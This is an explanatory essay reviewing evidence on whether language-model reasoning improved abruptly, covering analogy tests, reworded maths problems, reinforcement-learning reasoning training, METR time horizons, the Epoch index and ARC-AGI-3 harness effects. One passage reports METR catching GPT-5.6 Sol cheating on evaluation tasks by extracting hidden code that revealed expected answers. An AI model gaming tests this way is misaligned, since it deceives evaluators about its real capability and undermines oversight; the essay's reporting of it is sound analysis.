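In one of the researchers' tests, a string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Another test, Digit Matrices, uses a three-by-three grid with the last entry missing. If the rows are "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 _", the answer is 6. The researchers invented the Digit Matrices, so the problems could not have been online.

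GPT-3 did better than the average student on both tests, although the best student solved every matrix. The types of problem that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it.

Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that the letter problems might still resemble text on the internet. When they changed the problems, for example by shuffling the alphabet, GPT-3's scores fell noticeably, but people's did not.

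Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the solver the new order. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with each kind of alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly; people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

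They also altered the Digit Matrices, either by moving the blank to a random position or by using symbols instead of digits:

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols made little difference to the scores of people or GPT-4. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though it correctly located the blank in all nine checks. People's scores did not fall when the blank moved, and may have risen.

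In a third test, GPT-4 and people chose which of two stories was analogous to another story. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

These results bear on the phase-change claim, a connection that the debate about analogies largely overlooked. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on all three versions of the matrices. On the letter problems, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about ten points, but it was slightly behind the older GPT-3 on the simplest problems and only slightly ahead on the hardest (20% versus 16%). If general reasoning had changed abruptly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one would expect larger and more consistent gains on these tests. However, the models had to answer without writing out any steps, so the tests may have missed abilities that depend on doing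 so.

### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to their critics that failures on shuffled-alphabet problems could come from difficulty with counting rather than with analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

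They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It converted each letter to its position, so that a change from "b f z t" to "b f z n" became a change from 5 6 7 8 to 5 6 7 9. With this help, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Of its errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that solving these problems requires knowing only which letter comes next, not each letter's position. GPT-4 could name the next letter in an altered alphabet every time they asked. They also noted that code helped less with sorting letters and repairing a broken sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

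Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. The improvement could therefore have come from the written steps as much as from the counting. The experiment still shows that the failure was not a fixed limit of the model, because the same GPT-4 succeeded under different conditions.

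This weakness has nearly gone in the best models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used. Some problems involve neighbouring letters, and others involve letters two places apart, on which people had scored 51.5%.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
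|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4. But success is far from universal, and some of the averages include near-total failures. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, repaired only 3% of the broken sequences when the letters were two places apart. The study used a single shuffled alphabet, and the problems had been public for some time, so contamination is again possible. Testing the models on a new alphabet would be an easy way to check.

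### Reworded school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions. It turns the questions into templates, which a program can fill with different names and numbers to produce many versions. A harder variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a bakery sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and 3 of the afternoon loaves are slightly burnt. The bakery still sold 21 loaves, so a solver who subtracts the 3 has followed a familiar pattern instead of the question.

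*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the GSM-Symbolic study and found that the reworded variants had no statistically significant effect. It also accounted for the size of the numbers in each question, because larger numbers make arithmetic harder regardless of the wording. But it left out leading proprietary models and more recent ones, so it corrects the 2024 evidence without showing how well current models perform.

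The irrelevant clauses also make a question longer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the misleading content. For each misleading clause, the researchers wrote a harmless one containing the same number. If a model does worse with the misleading clause than with the harmless one, neither the length nor the extra number can be the reason. In a related check, harmless padding lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and by 1.6 points when they wrote out their steps.

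### The size of the change and its speed

A case study can show that a model is able to do something. If GPT-4 correctly used newly invented commands, it had that ability, however often it failed at other tasks. Giving GPT-3.5 the same test measures how much performance changed between the two models on that test. GPT-4's improvement ranged from 60 or 80 percentile points on the bar exam to none on the Digit Matrices, so no single figure describes how much better its reasoning was.

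Determining how suddenly the change came would require results from models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because a straight line, a gentle curve and a vertical step can all pass through the same two points. Even the average slope is unknown, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. The 85-point gain on the bar exam would average 85 points per tenfold increase in compute if GPT-4 used ten times as much as GPT-3.5, but half that if it used a hundred times as much. Differences in data and training methods may also account for part of the gain.

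Scores from intermediate models on the same exams are needed to tell whether GPT-4's reasoning emerged through a phase change. More tests of GPT-4 alone, however varied or well designed, could not show this. OpenAI had trained a series of smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss, but its report gives no bar exam scores for them.

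## The record of successive frontier models since GPT-4

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest. The first reasoning model, o1, made a much bigger advance in contests of this kind. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, and tested it on that year's AIME, a harder contest for pupils who have done well in the AMC. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the questions on average, while o1 solved 74%. If the reasoning of language models ever changed abruptly, it may have done so with reasoning models rather than with GPT-4.

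### How a model learns to reason at length

OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

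1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, giving its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran computer code against tests. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts in the required format. Nobody marked the reasoning itself.
3. The program compared each attempt with the others on the same problem, using A = (r − mean)/s, where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation s are those of all 16 rewards.
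4. The program adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive A more probable and those of the others less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Whatever the model did in the correct attempts, such as checking a result, becomes more likely next time. If all 16 attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can therefore only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally.

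DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the researchers never rewarded length, and it increasingly went back over its own work. The researchers reported a clear jump in both score and length at around step 8,200 of 10,400, but the jump came from doubling the maximum answer length at that point, so it is not evidence of a phase change.

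In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already went back over its solutions sometimes, before any reinforcement learning.

### More thinking time

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Developers can now choose how much effort a model makes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by a company that tests models independently, gives the results for each of Astra's settings on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks:

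| Effort | Score | Tokens written (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Moving from low to medium effort adds nine points for 1.8 times as many tokens, while moving from medium to maximum adds only five points for three times as many. There is no sign of a threshold, and the same network's score can vary by 14 points depending on effort. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless their effort settings are known.

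Models have also improved at tasks they must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on such tasks and measured their difficulty by how long they take people. Astra probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra did so well. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. So longer written reasoning accounts for only part of the recent progress.

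### New ability or better use of an old one

Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether this kind of training creates new abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

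A hypothetical test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16% to 45%, so the training appears successful. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second, for an average of 93%, while the trained model averages 50%.

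Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The base models also already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend that range.

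Two replies from 2025 dispute this. In one, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argued that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by accident. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME for all values of k. However, they relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems, and found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers they checked.

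In the other reply, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks. The model learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model was not a plain base model, because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

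Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used data from thousands of models to estimate the best score to expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. That score hardly changed from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, including one of broad knowledge and one of graduate-level science questions, but it kept rising in mathematics. Base models came close to the best attainable scores on the knowledge test but were far below them in mathematics. Later training therefore matters a great deal for mathematical reasoning, though the study cannot show whether it adds an ability or brings out one the model already has, because it did not compare scores over many attempts.

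Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any text, so with enough attempts it would write the solution to almost any problem, but nobody would say that it could solve them all. A model that needs two attempts is far more useful than one that needs a billion, particularly on the open mathematical problems that newer models have helped to solve. The evidence from Yue and colleagues still weakens the idea that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 acquired a kind of reasoning that their base models completely lacked.

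### The collapse on longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

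"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answered without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

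Exact-match scoring accounts for some of this collapse. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with 5 discs in 73% of attempts, with 8 discs in 8%, and with 10 discs almost never. But the scoring cannot explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began partly as a joke and contained errors of its own, made two important points. Some models had stopped listing moves because the list was too long, and had written that they were stopping. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat must carry several pairs of people across under certain restrictions, had no solution. When Lawsen asked the models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi, rather than a full list of moves, they wrote a correct one.

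Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed the impossible cases. But they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more discs, even when they could give the moves a few at a time, so the limit on answer length was not the only cause of failure.

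Later models could handle longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) measured how many simple steps a model could carry out in one answer. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000, and the next best model 432. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model without long reasoning, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Much of their success came from the harness, the software around the model.

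Models have also improved at long tasks that require more than repeating a simple rule. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with long runs and many decisions. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players. Apple found a real collapse in the models and puzzles it tested, but it was not a fixed limit on reasoning models.

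### How long a task models can complete

Contest scores and puzzles are hard to compare over several years, since tests go from too hard to too easy. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Then it gives the same tasks to each model and fits the curve

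P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. With β = 0.7 and a 50% horizon of two hours, for example, the 80% horizon would be about 30 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can do anything a person can do in that time, because the test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks about as long as its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

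These are some of the 50% horizons. They come from METR, except for Claude Opus 4.6's, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
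| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, it found a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

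The newest estimates are too uncertain to be very useful. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks. Its summary gave no 80% horizon for Sol.

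### Whether the horizon began to grow faster

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. The trend got steeper, but the horizon of the best models rose in a series of moderate steps. ryan_greenblatt, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, had thought that more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

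The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates use slightly different sets of models. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the revised tasks and random noise, and a small part to new testing software. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

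The unit of measurement may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

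This could explain part of the acceleration, because the best models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. But progress did not slow when they left it. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

Uncertainty in the human times seems to matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that several ways of accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time.

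A faster trend may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, estimated current growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute spending and they could no longer increase it so quickly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. In the basic version, a model of capability C should score

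1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, this puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even if each model has taken only some of the tests. Epoch originally fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It has since changed to a Bayesian version of the method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced to give better estimates of uncertainty.

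Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. It also noted a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's index. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something else began to speed up progress first.

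It is also unclear how sharp the break was. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier slope is uncertain too. Epoch considered smooth curves, including quadratic and exponential ones, as well as a line with a single break. A curve that bends gradually for two years can look much like two straight lines that meet in the middle.

A better comparison is between models from the same period. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Both groups had access to the same new chips and data, so this is fairly good evidence that the new training contributed to the faster gains. However, developers also put most of their effort into reasoning models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

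By late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 168. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, two well-known indices seemed to contradict each other. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Epoch put Astra clearly first with 169 points. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

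The contradiction is smaller in the two organisations' own pages. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis of the result for Epoch, gives Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra led by only two points, and it was behind Fable on software engineering.

Artificial Analysis revised its index the day after the release and again within a week, and the tie disappeared:

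| Index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis at launch, as Pixel Magazine reported it | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.2 | – | – | 4 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Epoch, in Lee's analysis | 166 | 162 | 4 |

The models were the same, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped a science test that had become too easy, added two tests of professional work, and given more weight to questions that developers could not have seen. It said it had planned these changes for months. The next revision, version 4.3, added a harder programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced a test of banking support. Pixel Magazine had reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor in banking support, among other areas.

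Nearly two thirds of Astra's six-point lead came from better programming and fewer invented answers. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, and Astra scored 19 points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds about 1.9 points. Another test, with a weight of 5%, measures how often a model gives a false answer when it does not know the right one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% to 51%, which adds about two more points. On a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did worse than its predecessor.

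An index can also hide a large gain on one test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% for Astra with a different harness. Depending on the measure, the same release could look like no progress, a modest gain or a large one.

### What a change of slope can show

A bend in the trend of AI progress can look like a continuous phase transition without being one. In a magnet, the slope of the magnetisation curve changes abruptly at the critical temperature, and physicists can attribute the change to temperature because they vary nothing else. Epoch and METR plot their scores against release date, and between 2023 and 2026 developers changed the amount of compute, the data, the training methods and the harnesses all at once. A steeper line could mean that models had begun to work differently,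 or only that companies were spending more.

The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. Growth from 5 minutes to 10 and then to 20 is a straight line if each doubling counts as one step, and a rising curve if the axis shows minutes. The size of Epoch's points similarly depends on the formula that connects capability with test scores. Agreement between the two measures is some reassurance, but both include many programming tasks with checkable answers, the kind developers now use for reinforcement learning. A model could therefore improve faster on both measures without improving faster at everything else.

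The newest results suggest that progress is uneven in this way. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

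## Tests of unfamiliar problems given to people and machines

A model that does badly at a company's work may be reasoning badly, or it may only lack knowledge that the employees have. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure reasoning separately from knowledge, using puzzles and games that need hardly any knowledge and people can solve without practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, introduced the first test in 2019. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

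### A puzzle and a game

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the cells inside the loops are yellow. Solving this requires an idea of "inside" but no schooling. People see the grids in colour, while a language model usually reads them as rows of digits, with 3 for green.

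According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle of this kind and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 and often combines several rules in a single puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a target pattern. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

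ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models noticed what each key did in cd82 but failed to work out the game. By its fourth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had found the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen what the paint key did, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for familiar games, including ones about falling sand.

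### What counts as human performance

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once. The testers prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

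The scoring rule measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. The score for each level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number, so the slowest possible success earns 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

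A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds, because the median excludes everyone who gave up on the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. However, ARC Prize dropped games that people found too hard, so the remaining games favour people.

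### The jump on ARC-AGI-1

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a "step-function increase", meaning a sudden jump.

The rise was less steep than it looks. An answer counts only if every cell of the grid is right, so gradual progress can look abrupt, as it did with three-digit addition. Specialised programs had also been improving for years. The best competition entry scored about 20% in 2020, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and 53.5% in 2024, by training a network further on each puzzle's examples.

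OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas people in the human tests had not practised on hundreds of similar puzzles. The o3 that customers later received was a different model.

Even so, the result is some of the better evidence for a real change in how models reason. The foundation reports that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite several more years of growth in size and data. Scale alone had not been enough, and the improvement apparently came from training models to reason before answering.

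ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for a shorter time. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of that progress may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's number codes for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. ARC Prize suspects that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

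### One model with two memories

Developers had less opportunity to prepare models for ARC-AGI-3, because most of its games are private and differ from the public ones. The table shows scores on the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize tests the models with a standard harness and, since September 2026, also with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that each developer designed for its model.

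| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In its list of results, ARC Prize does not name the harness Fable used to score 97.7%. The harness was presumably an adapter, since Fable's standard score is lower.

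The standard harness gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the moves and the notes the model wrote in its reply. A model could work out a rule, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again on the next move. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it also found that the oldest messages disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. The adapter keeps the private reasoning from move to move. When the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it (a step called compaction) instead of dropping the oldest messages.

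Astra used the same network with the adapter and with the standard harness. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including the one with no private reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. It did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort, which may be because a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into its replies, and the standard harness keeps those replies.

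Many news reports of Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

The other fair comparison requires a score for Sol with the better memory. OpenAI had tried similar settings on the public games, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol's semi-private score would be about 22% if the settings multiplied it by the same factor, or about 33% if they added the same 25 points. An estimate of about 30% is therefore reasonable, which makes Astra's gain about 70 points. That is still very large for a single release, but Sol's score was not close to zero. Less than six weeks before Astra came out, Claude Opus 5 had also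 scored 30.2%, so the leading models as a group improved in several steps.

A more elaborate harness raised Sol's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. The researchers reran the games it had done badly on and kept the higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The result still suggests that Sol had much of the ability needed but did not organise its work well enough to use it. ARC Prize saw Astra build compact models of the games' rules by itself, so part of the difference between the two may be that Sol needed a harness to do this.

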